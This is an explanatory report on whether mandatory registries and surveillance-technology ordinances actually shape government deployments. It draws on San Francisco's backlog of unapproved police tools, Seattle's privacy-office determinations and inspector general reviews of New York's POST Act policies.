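# Do mandatory registries of deployed AI systems produce real oversight?

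## What a registry of deployed systems is and how it is supposed to work

A deployment registry is a list, required by law or executive order, of the AI, algorithmic or surveillance systems in use. It records who uses each system and for what purpose. The list is usually public and kept by a government agency. Many registries also include an account of what each system costs and whom it might harm, or rules for its use. The systems range from software that scores benefit claims to licence plate readers, which are camera systems that record the plates of passing vehicles in a searchable database.

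Governments have adopted registers quickly. Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city algorithm registers in September 2020, and by 2024 the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, had mapped 69 active repositories worldwide (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, 2026). Legal requirements to keep one are less common. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) cites an OECD survey in which 35 of 36 countries used AI in government. Three of them had a mandatory repository of uses, and ten more had a voluntary one. Cities and counties in the United States began earlier, in 2016, with laws on surveillance technology, and have the longest record available.

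It is much less clear whether any of this changes what governments deploy. Peljto and colleagues conclude from the European literature that registers do more to make officials think about their own systems than to let outsiders hold anyone to account. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study involving a Dutch municipality, reports that register entries were too abstract for outsiders to use, and that merely stating that a risk assessment exists may give the public a false sense of security. Critics call the worst case "transparency theater", a phrase that *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) also uses. A registry that nobody reads takes up staff time and can make an unvetted system look vetted. A registry that worked would be a fairly cheap form of control, since it bans nothing in advance and needs no large inspectorate.

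### Laws that publish and laws that can refuse

A disclosure-only law requires publication but gives no one the power to refuse the system. New York City's POST Act, for example, makes the police publish a policy for each surveillance tool. Under an approval law, an elected body must approve the system or the policy for its use. San Francisco's ordinance, for example, requires a vote of the Board of Supervisors.

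Approval laws and disclosure-only laws can look much the same on paper. Both may require an impact report (an agency's account of what a technology does, what it costs and how it may affect rights) and a use policy (the published rules on permitted uses, data kept, access and sharing), and both may invite public comment. But if the council is unhappy with what the agency reports, only an approval law lets it block the agency from going ahead by voting no. A disclosure-only law gives the council more information but no new powers. It can complain, hold a hearing or perhaps trim a budget, all of which it could do before.

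Most American surveillance ordinances, the local laws that make agencies disclose their surveillance technology, also require an elected body's approval. *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), surveys 19 jurisdictions and lists only two, New York and New Orleans, that do not require it. In a few of the others, the requirement covers only certain technologies or places.

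*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) offers an independent argument for the approval design. It examines 41 policies that rely on a person to check an algorithm's individual outputs, such as a judge who can overrule a risk score. Green found that most research suggests people cannot do this checking reliably, so the policies lend legitimacy to faulty tools. He proposes institutional oversight instead, in which an agency first justifies in writing why it should use the algorithm at all, and may adopt it only after the justification has received democratic review and approval. A registry can supply the written justification, but only an approval law makes adoption depend on that review and approval.

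### The model bill and the usual sequence

Most of the ordinances follow a template from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). According to the digital-rights group EFF, the ACLU's California affiliates developed a model ordinance in 2014, and Santa Clara County passed the first such law in 2016. That year the ACLU took the effort national under the name Community Control Over Police Surveillance. The ACLU's *Community Control Over Police Surveillance Effort Launches with First Wave of Legislation* lists 17 partner organisations, from the NAACP to the Tenth Amendment Center, and a set of principles. Two of these principles matter especially for a registry. Councils should approve specific technologies for specific uses, never surveillance in general, and they should not exempt technology an agency already has.

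The template defines surveillance technology broadly. An early version, ACLU of Massachusetts' *An Act To Promote Transparency and Protect Civil Rights and Civil Liberties*, covers any electronic device or software capable of collecting or analysing information that could be associated with a particular person or group. Its examples range from closed-circuit cameras to predictive policing software. It excludes ordinary office equipment, parking-ticket devices and simple handheld cameras, unless someone adapts them for surveillance.

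The current text, the ACLU's *An Act To Promote Transparency and Protect Civil Rights and Civil Liberties* (2024), requires an agency to get the council's approval before it applies for a grant to buy surveillance technology, asks vendors for proposals, acquires or borrows the technology, or uses an existing tool for a new purpose. This early timing is sensible because a council has a harder choice to make if it first hears of a system after the contract is signed.

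1. The agency submits an impact report. It covers how the technology works, its purpose, how the agency will choose where to deploy it, its cost, its possible harms to civil rights and liberties, and the specific measures that will guard against them.
2. With it comes a proposed use policy. This sets out authorised and prohibited uses, what data the agency will collect and how long it will keep them, who else may have them, who will audit compliance, and how residents can complain.
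3. Both documents go on the city's website for at least 21 days. The council then holds a public hearing with written, oral and online testimony. (The early version was slower: 45 days between submission and hearing, with a separate community meeting along the way.)
4. The council votes. It may ask for revisions first, and it may approve only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal safeguards civil rights and liberties, and that the uses will not discriminate or have a disparate impact on any community.
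5. Each year the agency files an annual report on how it used the technology, with whom it shared data, what complaints and policy violations arose, and what the system cost. The council must then decide afresh whether the technology still meets the standard for approval. If it does not, the council must end its use or change the policy.

Systems already in use when the ordinance passed go through the same process on a deadline. The agency has 120 days to start, and it must stop using the system if the council has not approved it within 180 days of the submission. Delay therefore works against the agency, which would normally have an advantage because the system is already installed.

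Some cities have adapted the ACLU's template bill by adding a privacy commission, an appointed advisory body that reviews each proposal before the council votes. The bill itself has a weaker version, a community committee that issues general guidance once a year. Many ordinances also allow emergency use of a technology without an approved policy, called exigent use, if it is reported afterwards.

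*Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing* (Fidler, 2020) counted 14 such laws in September 2020. On 3 September 2026, ACLU of Georgia (2026) put the number at 26 cities, with nearly 18 million residents. That is probably a little low. ACLU of Wisconsin's *Community Control Over Police Surveillance* gave the same figure in March, so the September count seems to leave out Urbana, Illinois, whose council voted in August to require its own approval for new police technology (WAND-TV, *Urbana City Council passes sweeping surveillance tech regulations*). Two more places had acted by 9 November. Quincy, Massachusetts, will require a public hearing before the city signs with a new surveillance vendor (Boston 25 News, *Quincy approves new rules for surveillance cameras, license plate readers*, 2026), and Anchorage, Alaska, has new reporting and oversight requirements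 (*Anchorage Police Surveillance Tools Get New Oversight Under City Ordinance*, 2026). The total in late 2026 is therefore between 26 and 30, depending on how closely a law must resemble the template to count.

### The chain from filing to decision

For a registry to alter a deployment, five things have to happen in order:

- the law covers the system;
- the agency files an entry for it;
- the entry contains enough for a reader to judge the system;
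- someone with the power to act on it reads it;
- that person or body decides differently as a result.

The later links have their own research literature, most of it about companies. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) studies "targeted transparency", meaning rules that compel an organisation to publish standardised facts in order to change a specific behaviour, rather than to inform the public for its own sake. When such rules work, they work through an "action cycle" in which the organisation publishes the facts, users take them into account in their decisions, and the organisation notices the change in users' behaviour and changes its practice in response. If any of these steps fails, the practice stays the same.

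The best example in *Full Disclosure* is restaurant hygiene grading. Since 1998 Los Angeles County has made restaurants post a grade of A, B or C in the window. Early research found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, that kitchens became cleaner, and that fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness. Putting the same inspection results in an online database would probably have done much less. *Full Disclosure* gives three conditions for people to use information in their decisions: they must see it as valuable for their own goals, it must fit the way they already decide (including the time and place), and they must be able to understand it. The window grade meets all three and takes diners almost no effort to use.

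Labels on hazardous workplace chemicals worked poorly by comparison. Many workers found it daunting to change jobs or persuade a manager to use different chemicals, so the labels were of little use to them. A resident who reads a filing about police cameras is in a similar or worse position, because residents can't switch to another police department. They can complain, vote or organise, but each of these is slow and involves many issues besides cameras.

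In theory, the main reason to expect more from approval laws is that a council vote puts the filing in front of people who can refuse approval, at the time they have to decide. They may still not read or understand it. EFF observes that many elected officials lack the technical knowledge to make these decisions unassisted, so it recommends an expert reviewing body. Under a disclosure-only law, intermediaries such as journalists and advocacy groups have to turn the filing into political pressure. *Full Disclosure* credits intermediaries with a pivotal role in mortgage-lending and toxic-pollution disclosure, but also stresses that the conditions under which such groups form are demanding and may lie outside a legislator's control.

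Disclosure sometimes changes behavior before anyone reads what was disclosed. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) note in *Targeting Transparency* that some chemical companies that had to publish their toxic emissions cut them before the public and press had responded. Something like this may happen inside agencies too. Peljto and colleagues describe Dutch research in which registering a system made civil servants consider whether it was justified and what its legal basis was. Counting what readers did with the filings would miss this effect. The effect seems likely to be weaker where officials have learned that no one reads the filings.

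### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how the links combine. It starts with 1,000 systems used by a city's agencies. Each percentage below is a share of the systems left after the previous step.

| Step | Share that passes (invented) | Systems left |
|---|---|---|
| The law covers the system | 80% | 800 |
| The agency files an entry | 70% | 560 |
| The entry is informative | 50% | 280 |
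| Someone able to refuse scrutinises it | 30% | 84 |

The product, 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, is 0.084, so about 8% of the systems receive real review. No single figure looks disastrous, and a city could truthfully report that its law covers four systems in five. The fifth link is whether a review changes a decision. If one review in ten did, the registry would alter about eight deployments out of 1,000.

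Because the shares are multiplied together, the smallest one offers the most room for improvement. Perfect coverage would raise the result only from 8.4% to 10.5%, whereas perfect scrutiny of the informative filings would raise it to 28%. Advocates who focus on widening the definition of a covered system may gain less than they hope if nobody reads the existing filings.

The main weakness of this calculation is that it counts all systems equally. The 8% figure is too high if the uncovered fifth contains the most intrusive tools, and too low if councils skim the routine filings and concentrate on the few that matter.

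### Tests of meaningful oversight

Oversight through a registry is meaningful to the extent that it passes five tests. The first is completeness, which combines the first two links. The law must cover the systems that matter, and agencies must file entries for them. Completeness is hard to measure from the registry alone because the registry doesn't show which systems are missing, so evidence has to come from outside sources such as purchase records, audits or lawsuits.

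An entry must also be informative enough for a reader to learn what the particular system does, what data it keeps, who receives that data and what could go wrong. Text that could equally describe a different product does not meet this requirement.

A law that requires only disclosure fails the test of review by someone able to refuse a system, because it gives no one that power. A law that requires approval can also fail the test if legislators vote without examining the system. EFF, which supports approval laws, acknowledges the risk that legislatures become "mere rubber stamps".

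Effect on deployment is the most important test and the hardest to apply. A refusal is the clearest sign of an effect, but a narrower use policy, a proposal that an agency withdraws before the vote, and a later cancellation also count. A council that never refuses may be approving proposals without real scrutiny, or agencies may have stopped bringing it proposals that would fail. Comparing draft and final policies, and looking at what never reached a vote, can distinguish the two. The ACLU bill would help because it would require the council to publish each year how many requests it approved, rejected and sent back for changes.

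Finally, enforcement supports the other four. Under the bill, anyone may sue over a violation, a successful plaintiff recovers legal fees, and a knowing violation is a misdemeanour with a fine of up to $2,500. Under a law without such provisions, an agency faces no penalty for filing late or not at all.

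## Which systems get listed, and which filings are missing

The agency that wants to use a system usually decides for itself whether the law covers that system, and then files the entry. San Francisco is a useful example because the city publishes its list twice a year and its own auditors have checked how departments comply.

### How a system gets onto the list

The legal definition is the first thing that determines which systems get listed. San Francisco's 2019 ordinance applies to software, devices and systems "designed, or primarily intended to collect, retain, process, or share" information that someone could associate with an individual or group. The information may be audio, visual, location, thermal, biometric or olfactory.

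San Francisco's surveillance technology ordinance covers a good deal of fairly mild equipment. The city's Committee on Information Technology, which administers the ordinance, lists 93 technologies with an approved use policy as of 1 March 2026 in its *Biannual Surveillance Technology Inventory Report* (2026). Of these, 36 are social media monitoring tools, including the Asian Art Museum's and the Department of Early Childhood's. The list also includes the public library's visitor counters and print-management system. The city's auditors object in *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (San Francisco Controller's Office, 2025) that a device for anonymously counting park visitors goes through the same procedure as a drone capable of facial recognition.

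San Francisco's definition depends on what a product is for, so it is unclear whether it covers a general data-analysis program that a department later uses to rank people. Read literally, the ordinance might cover software that scores benefit claims, since that software processes information about individuals. But the March 2026 list has no category for software that scores people or their applications for services. Perhaps the city uses none, or perhaps nobody there thinks of such software as surveillance. San Diego's definition, which the San Diego Police Department's *Annual Surveillance Report* (2025) quotes, adds the verbs "observes" and "analyzes". That makes it slightly clearer that analysis counts, though San Francisco's "process" probably includes much of the same activity. San Francisco also exempts 17 types of technology outright.

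In the second step, the agency judges for itself whether the rules cover a system, and San Francisco has tied this judgement to purchasing. Before a department starts to buy information technology, it must certify to the city's contracting office that it has completed an applicability test. The test is a series of questions about whether the product is surveillance technology and whether an approved policy already covers the intended use. If the purchase needs a new policy, the committee's staff send the department an online toolkit that turns the department's answers into drafts of an impact report and a use policy.

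San Francisco has two further checks. Its *OCA Technology Purchasing Guidebook* tells departments to develop the policy before they sign a contract, and its Administrative Code requires a department seeking money for surveillance technology to attach an approved policy to its budget request.

All of these checks depend on a purchase, so they will not stop a free trial, a borrowed device or a new feature a vendor adds to a product already under contract. The approved list does include Tweetdeck, a social media tool listed as freeware, so departments sometimes report things they never bought, but no purchasing check would have forced them to. The department also answers the test questions itself, and an honest official who doesn't think of a product as surveillance will answer no.

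In Seattle, a central privacy office decides whether a technology is surveillance. City staff must submit an assessment before they acquire any non-standard technology, and the city publishes the office's decisions and reasons every quarter. Seattle Information Technology's *2026 Second Quarter Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2026) covers 104 technologies that the office reviewed between April and June 2026. One, a set of fire department drones, needed a new impact report. Eleven fell under impact reports that the council had already approved, two qualified for an exclusion, and the office judged the other 90 not to be surveillance. The office reviewed 67 technologies in the third quarter of 2025 and 69 in the fourth. It classed three of these as surveillance, and all three were exempt. The 240 reviews in these three quarters led to one new impact report.

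A low yield isn't a failure in itself, since most of what a city buys has little to do with watching people. The office found that one of the 90, an AI translation app called Pocketalk, did not meet the definition, which requires a primary purpose of observing or analysing identifiable people. That seems right under a surveillance law, but a resident whose words the app mistranslates to an official has a real grievance, and a list meant to cover AI in general should include the app.

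The Seattle decisions also show how one entry can cover many products. The privacy office placed Passware Kit Ultimate, a tool for getting into encrypted devices, under an existing impact report on phone and computer extraction tools because it resembled products already in use. A new review is necessary only for a "material change", meaning a capability or use that the approved report does not include. The council therefore does not have to vote on every replacement laptop, but the privacy office decides which products count as a material change.

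### Algorithms that staff did not recognise

A registry may list a system without identifying it as algorithmic. Seattle's 2017 ordinance required a master list of surveillance technologies and a series of impact reports. Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft published a case study of it in 2019. The study's main finding, as summarised in *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (Katell, Dailey and colleagues, 2019), was that the staff who carried out the ordinance did not consider any of the listed technologies to be algorithmic systems. Yet several used machine learning, including facial recognition and optical character recognition, which turns a picture of a number plate into text. Staff focused on what data each tool collected and what that meant for privacy.

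The ordinance treats a licence plate reader as a device that gathers data, which directs attention to how long the police keep the data and who else can see them. An agency can answer both questions fully without mentioning how often the software misreads a plate. *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* (2022), a summary by the advocacy group Secure Justice, describes a case in which a reader got one digit of Denise Green's plate wrong, no officer checked it, and seven officers pulled her from her car at gunpoint. San Francisco paid her $495,000 over the stop, which shorter data retention would not have prevented.

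Redrafting the definition only partly solves the problem. Katell and colleagues, who built a flowchart to help residents tell whether a government system contains an algorithm, note that even Microsoft Excel can be an automated decision system. A list of device types will never include every spreadsheet that ranks people. A law could instead require agencies to report what each listed system infers and how often it is wrong, but their staff would have to know this or get it from the vendor.

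The finding concerns one city in the first years of its law, and officials are much more familiar with AI now. San Francisco's March 2026 list includes a police pilot called "Video Analytics with AI", and the board approved video analytics for transit vehicles in 2024. So later registries can record AI by name, at least when it is used with cameras.

### San Francisco's backlog

San Francisco's ordinance gave departments until 29 August 2019 to submit an inventory of their surveillance technology, and until 27 December 2019 to propose a use policy for each item. The city completed the inventory but badly missed the second deadline. The Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, did not adopt its first use policy until July 2021.

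The San Francisco Controller's Office reported in an October 2025 audit that the city had 53 approved use policies by August 2024, while 31 technologies in use since before the ordinance still had no approved policy. Of those 31, 22 belonged to the police department.

The rest of the audit uses small samples. The auditors tested the approval procedure in 11 of the 22 departments with approved policies, and annual reporting in 12 departments whose policies dated from 2021, examining one technology in each department. Both were convenience samples, so the results don't generalise statistically to other departments or technologies. More importantly for completeness, both samples included only departments that had already obtained a policy, so neither could have included a department that never filed anything. The backlog count isn't limited to departments with policies, but it comes from the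 committee's inventories, so it includes only systems that departments had reported.

The committee's later reports show how slowly the list moves:

| Date | Technologies with an approved policy | Reviewed draft, no board approval | Other technologies without a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 92 | 10 | 43 |
| September 2025 | 93 | 14 | 35 |
| March 2026 | 93 | 10 | 38 |

The figures come from the committee's March 2025 and September 2025 reports and the 2026 report cited above. In the twelve months they cover, the board approved one new policy, for red-light and no-right-turn cameras. The last figure in the table consists of the police video analytics pilot and 37 technologies that predate the ordinance. Those 37 can't be compared directly with the auditors' 31, because the committee counts a shared public Wi-Fi network once for each of eight departments and puts reviewed drafts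 in a separate group.

Police technologies are much less likely to have an approved policy than those of other departments. Only three of the 93 approved technologies belong to the police: licence plate readers, the ShotSpotter gunshot detector, and access to cameras owned by others. The police also account for 26 of the 37 older technologies without a policy. Other departments have 90 approved technologies and 11 older ones without a policy, and eight of those 11 are the Wi-Fi network. The San Francisco Committee on Information Technology reported in March 2026 that 66% of the city's listed surveillance technologies had an approved policy, but that figure is very misleading for the police department.

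Some of the missing police policies are for significant tools, including an automatic biometric identification system, the location tool CellHawk, and GrayKey, which extracts data from locked phones. Seattle's council has approved an impact report that covers GrayKey, so it is evidently possible to write a public account of such a tool. Some of the delay comes after an agency has drafted its policy. San Francisco's police have drafted one on phone and computer extraction, which an advisory board reviewed in June 2023, but the Board of Supervisors had still not approved it in March 2026. Policies for two kinds of ankle monitor used by the adult probation department had been awaiting approval since October 2022.

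### Why an old system can wait

The San Francisco ordinance lets a department keep using a technology that was already in use when the ordinance passed, until the board approves or denies a proposed policy. The filing was due in December 2019, but a department that missed the deadline did not have to stop using the technology.

Suppose the police already had a phone-extraction tool in 2020. If they filed, they would at best get permission to keep using it, probably with some restrictions, and at worst be refused. If they did not file, they kept the tool on their own terms. Filing also took staff time, and its only benefit was protection from criticism or a lawsuit, which did eventually come. The ACLU's template avoids this incentive not to file by setting a 180-day cut-off for old systems.

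The rule alone may not explain the missing policies, since it applied to every department and most of them filed anyway. The San Francisco Controller's Office reports that the committee blamed limited staff, departments' varying capacity, and the pandemic. These surely slowed things down, but they don't obviously explain why the police have three approved technologies and 26 older ones without a policy. Police tools may be harder to write policies for, though, and the department has many of them. The most likely explanation is that delay had no consequences under the rule, and the police had more reason than the library to delay.

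Since March 2024, inaction by the board has allowed the police to keep using new technology, as it already did for older tools. Under the current San Francisco Administrative Code, the police may acquire and use a new tool for a year before they submit a policy. After that they may continue unless the board passes an ordinance that disapproves it. For example, the committee recommended a policy for police tracking devices in September 2024, according to a 2026 ordinance text from the San Francisco Board of Supervisors. More than 17 months later, the committee's list still showed no board approval, and the police could keep using the devices.

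### Lists of very different lengths

If similar governments use similar technology, an unusually short list should raise suspicion. *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* reports that Santa Clara County had policies covering more than 130 types of technology by January 2022, while the other six California jurisdictions with surveillance ordinances averaged about ten policies each. San Francisco identified more than 180 technologies in its first survey, but people involved generally agreed afterwards that the ordinance had never applied to dozens of them. These figures are round and come from Secure Justice, which campaigns for such laws, so they are best treated as orders of magnitude.

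They also count different things. Santa Clara's number is for types of technology covered by policies, while San Francisco's is for items that departments reported before anyone had settled which ones belonged. One policy can cover dozens of products, and San Francisco has 58 policies for 93 technologies. San Francisco's count was too high, seemingly because departments that had to decide quickly reported generously, so self-reporting does not always produce an undercount.

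Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Oakland show a similar gap. *New CCOPS on the Beat* (DeGroff and Cahn, 2021), an assessment for the advocacy group S.T.O.P., found that Cambridge had reported on over 40 technologies in 23 departments by February 2020. The police used 26 of them. Oakland, a much larger city, had approved seven technologies by the end of that year. Cambridge's list included tools still under consideration, while Oakland's figure counts only approvals, so the gap doesn't equal the number of missing filings. It does suggest that in late 2020 Oakland's approved policies covered only part of what the city was using.

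### The unknown total

A registry's completeness is the number of systems it lists divided by the number in use. Nobody outside the agencies knows the second number, and a large city's central office may not know it either. In San Francisco, 66% of the 141 listed technologies have an approved policy. If the list covered only 80% of the technologies in use (an invented figure), the true total would be about 176, and the share with a policy would fall to 53%.

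An outsider can't tell from the list whether the police have more or fewer tools than a year ago. Seven police tools listed in March 2025, including the alert system Dataminr First Alert and a drone detector, were absent in September. None had gained an approved policy, and the September report contains no explanation for their absence. The police may have retired some of them, and at least one may simply have a new name. Two phone-forensics products from the company Cellebrite first appear by name in March 2026, although the committee states that they were in use before July 2019. It may previously have counted them under the draft policy on extraction tools.

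Emergency use is even harder to count. San Francisco keeps no central record of it, so the auditors could examine only the reports that departments had posted online. The police had posted six reports, and no other department had posted any. The auditors did not establish whether the other departments had posted none because they had no emergencies.

Purchase records are probably the most useful independent check, since contracts, invoices and grant applications exist whether or not anyone regards a product as surveillance. For example, several of the Seattle police requests in 2026 came from a grant application connected with the FIFA World Cup, and an outsider could compare such an application with the city's list. Purchase records miss products that were free or borrowed, and a vague product name on an invoice may reveal little.

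Public records requests can fill some of these gaps, but requesters usually need to know roughly what to ask for, and DeGroff and Cahn note that police technology can be difficult to uncover even this way. They also cite the Atlas of Surveillance, a public database from EFF and the University of Nevada, Reno, which had recorded over 6,300 uses of surveillance technology by American police by December 2020. A technology listed in the Atlas but not in a city's registry is a good lead on a missing filing, though a technology's absence from the Atlas is very little evidence that police don't use it.

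Leaks and accidental discoveries sometimes reveal systems that the other methods miss. San Jose's police bought a drone with federal grant money without telling the public, and apologised after the purchase became known. Such cases prove that an undisclosed system existed, but they occur too irregularly for anyone to estimate how many others there are.

Comparing two lists can give a rough estimate of the total number of systems, using a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a registry lists 100 systems and a separate search of purchase records finds 40, of which 30 are on the registry. The registry then covers 75% of the systems found in the search. If it covers the same share of all systems, the total is 100 ÷ 0.75, or about 133, and about 33 are unlisted.

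The estimate is reliable only if the two lists are independent. In practice, both are likely to include a large contract with a well-known vendor and to miss a free trial in a detective unit. The registry would then look more complete than it is, so the 33 is better read as a minimum.

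## What the filings say: New York's police technology policies

New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act, which became law in July 2020, is the main test of a disclosure-only law. The New York City Police Department (NYPD) writes its own policies under the act, and nobody outside the department can rewrite them.

The NYPD filed much faster than San Francisco's police, who still had only three approved policies in March 2026. It published 36 draft policies on 11 January 2021, the Act's 180-day deadline, and the final versions that April, according to the NYC Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD's Response to the POST Act* (2022). An agency that can publish its policies without anyone else's agreement has little reason to be late, but also little reason to put much in them.

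### What the Act requires

The Act covers equipment, software and systems "capable of, used or designed for" collecting, keeping, processing or sharing audio, video, location, thermal, biometric or similar information. That is broader than San Francisco's definition, because a tool can count for what it is able to do, even if the police bought it for something else. The required document, an "impact and use policy", combines an impact report with a use policy. It must address ten subjects:

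1. what the technology can do;
2. the rules and restrictions on its use, including whether the police get a court's authorisation first;
3. safeguards against unauthorised access to the data;
4. how long the police keep the data, and who may see and use them;
5. how members of the public can get access to the data;
6. whether outside bodies have access, what kind of body they are, what they may receive and under what restrictions;
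7. training;
8. internal audits and oversight;
9. any tests or reports on health and safety;
10. any potentially disparate impact of the policy on groups that the city's human rights law protects.

None of the ten asks how often the police use the technology, what it costs or whether it works.

The NYPD must publish a draft policy for a new technology at least 90 days before using it. The public has 45 days to comment, the police commissioner must consider the comments, and the department then has another 45 days to publish the final policy. If the police enhance an existing technology or find a new use for it, they only have to write an addendum to the existing policy, with no public comment.

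Each year the inspector general for the NYPD, whose office is part of the city's Department of Investigation, must assess whether the police comply with their published policies, describe any known or reasonably suspected violations, and recommend revisions. The recommendations are not binding, but the NYPD must reply within 90 days.

The first round of public comment did little to improve the policies. The NYPD received 7,819 comments and classed 7,392 as potential spam. It told the inspector general that the rest were identical copies of a template from two advocacy groups, Amnesty International and S.T.O.P. Three department lawyers reviewed the comments. Commenters pointed out that the drafts on facial recognition and social media analysis used the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", which have no standard definition. The department responded by deleting the terms,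 so the final policies contained less information about AI than the drafts.

### Policies too general to audit

S.T.O.P. argued in *Above the Law* (2021) that the NYPD had not made a good-faith effort to comply. In a first report in November 2022, the inspector general concluded that the department had "largely complied", because every policy contained something under each of the ten headings. But the office also concluded that it could not carry out the audit the Act required, because most of the policies were too generic to check against what the police did.

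In the section on outside access to data, for example, all 36 policies stated that other government agencies have limited access to NYPD systems, which the department grants case by case under written agreements. It's hard to think of a disclosure that would break this rule. If a policy instead named the agencies with access, an auditor could check the records for disclosures to any others.

The inspector general took the policy on licence plate readers, marked its standard passages, and counted how many of the 36 policies contained identical or nearly identical text:

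| Section | Policies with the same or nearly the same text |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | 0% |
| Rules for use | 83% |
| Safeguards against unauthorised access | 92% |
| Retention, access and use of data | 83% |
| Public access to data | 94% |
| Outside bodies | 67% |
| Training | 75% |
| Internal audit and oversight | 64% |
| Health and safety | 92% |
| Disparate impact | 86% |

These percentages somewhat overstate the problem. If the same password system protects several databases, it makes sense to describe it in the same words each time, and the inspector general accepts that shared text can be fine where the rules are identical. The capabilities sections had no boilerplate, and the office found the one on licence plate readers clear and comprehensive. A resident could learn from these policies roughly what a tool does, but much less about how the police use it.

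Even the specific passages could be unclear. The licence plate policy gave a retention period of five years for plate data, but it also listed periods from one year to permanent for "case investigation records", without explaining when a plate scan becomes such a record. Someone whose plate was scanned in 2021 could not tell whether the police would delete the scan in 2022, in 2026 or never. The section on training mentioned only "command level training".

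The Act requires each policy to identify the type of data that outside bodies may receive and the restrictions on those bodies, but the policies generally identified neither. Of the 36 policies, 33 stated that there were no known health and safety issues. The NYC Department of Investigation asked what the police had done to find out, and learned that they had done no new research.

Seattle's report on its police licence plate readers shows that an agency can disclose far more than New York does. It runs to 353 pages and names the outside bodies with access to the data, while New York's policy on the same technology is about ten pages long. Few council members will read 353 pages, but a list of those bodies would easily fit in a ten-page policy.

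### The impact of the policy or of the technology

The Act's wording made its section on discrimination nearly useless. The Act requires the NYPD to report the disparate impacts of the "impact and use policy", and the NYPD took this to mean the policy document rather than the technology. City law already forbids the police to write a policy that is biased against a protected group, so this reading produces the same answer every time. All 36 policies stated that their safeguards "mitigate the risk of impartial and biased law enforcement". The repeated error ("impartial" for "partial") suggests that nobody read the text closely before publishing it.

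Only five of the 36 policies discussed the possible disparate impact of the technology itself. They covered facial recognition, the criminal group database (a list of alleged gang members), mobile X-ray equipment, data analysis tools and the ShotSpotter gunshot detector. The inspector general accepted that the NYPD's reading largely met the Act's requirement, but recommended that the department discuss the technology's own impact anyway. For licence plate readers, that would mean explaining which neighbourhoods have the most cameras and whose movements the police look up most often.

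Even a policy that addresses the real question can be wrong. The facial recognition policy acknowledged that some algorithms perform poorly on some racial and ethnic groups, and cited an unnamed federal study as evidence that human review could correct the errors. When the inspector general's staff asked for the study, the police pointed to one by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The staff read it and found that human review was outside its scope. They were able to catch the error because the policy's claim was specific enough to check.

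### What investigators found behind two policies

The NYC Department of Investigation interviewed the units involved with two technologies, facial recognition and social media analysis, and compared the policies with actual practice. It found several important facts that readers could not have learned from the policies.

The NYPD runs its facial recognition searches through a portal that belongs to a federal anti-drug programme. The programme, not the NYPD, holds many of the records of each search, including the software's estimate of how likely it is that two faces match. Investigators may edit the photograph of the unknown person before a search. This is common practice, but bad edits can lead to misidentification. Under model guidelines, investigators make edits in a set order, run a new search at certain stages and log every change. The NYPD had no such guidelines. Its staff sometimes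 edited photographs in Microsoft Paint, a basic drawing program, and they kept the edited images but no log of the individual edits.

The social media policy stated that officers could see only public information, or information that a user's privacy settings allowed them to see. This was accurate but misleading, because officers also created fake accounts and persuaded targets to accept them as contacts. The department kept no history of what investigators did in the program, did not know whether the vendor kept one, and could not produce the vendor's terms of use. Rewriting vague policies is only part of the remedy, because even a specific policy could not have been audited when the department had no records to compare it with.

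### One policy for several technologies

The 36 policies covered more than 36 technologies because the NYPD put related tools into groups, such as "situational awareness cameras" and "data analysis tools", and published one policy for each group. It told the inspector general that many tools work in much the same way, that the Act does not require an inventory of every technology, and that grouping helped it meet the 180-day deadline and spared officers from memorising dozens of repetitive policies. At a council hearing in December 2023, the department added that it saw no need for a separate policy and comment period for each type of hardware.

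These points are reasonable up to a certain level of detail, since nobody benefits from a separate policy for each model of the same camera. But if the police can place a new tool in an existing group, they can start using it at once, without giving the public or the council the 90-day notice. The agency that wants the tool decides whether it is new, much as San Francisco's departments decide whether a product counts as surveillance technology.

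The inspector general argued that the Act does not allow this. The Act defines a policy in relation to "a surveillance technology", in the singular. It also has separate procedures for new technologies and for enhancements, and the 90-day wait would serve little purpose if the police could avoid it by choosing a broad enough category. However, the office could not check whether the existing groups were sensible, because the internal list the police showed it did not describe what each technology could do, and some entries were themselves groups.

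The office relaxed its position slightly in its next report. The NYC Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (May 2024) accepts grouping tools if they are substantially similar in capability and manner of use and the policy names each one.

### Five new tools and no new policies

The May 2024 report examined five technologies that the NYPD introduced in 2023:

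- Digidog, a remotely operated four-legged robot;
- K5, a security robot;
- StarChase, which attaches GPS trackers to moving vehicles;
- a phone app from the company IDEMIA that collects and compares fingerprints;
- an augmented reality app that shows police data about a place when an officer points a phone at it.

The police published addenda to existing policies rather than a new policy for any of the five tools. The addenda came out on 11 April 2023, the day the mayor and police commissioner presented the first three tools at a press conference. A police spokesperson told City & State (2023) that the tools were "enhancements" of existing cameras and GPS technology, so the 90-day period did not apply. The public therefore had no chance to comment on any of the five before the police adopted them.

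The inspector general agreed with the police about four of the five. It considered K5, StarChase and the two apps to be enhancements or new uses of existing technologies, so an addendum was the right procedure. However, the resulting policies lacked some of the required information. The Legal Aid Society, which had filed a complaint about the addenda, said the report confirmed that the NYPD "continues to violate the POST Act", according to City & State (2024).

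The clear disagreement was over the Digidog robot. The police had placed it under the policy for situational awareness cameras in 2021, and in 2023 they thought the policy didn't even need an addendum. But purchase records showed that the two robots they bought in 2023 could do much more than the one they had leased before. Each had thermal cameras and an arm that could open doors and move objects. The police had also bought a laser scanner that maps its surroundings in 3D and a sensor that detects hazardous gases. The camera policy did not mention any of this equipment in connection with Digidog.

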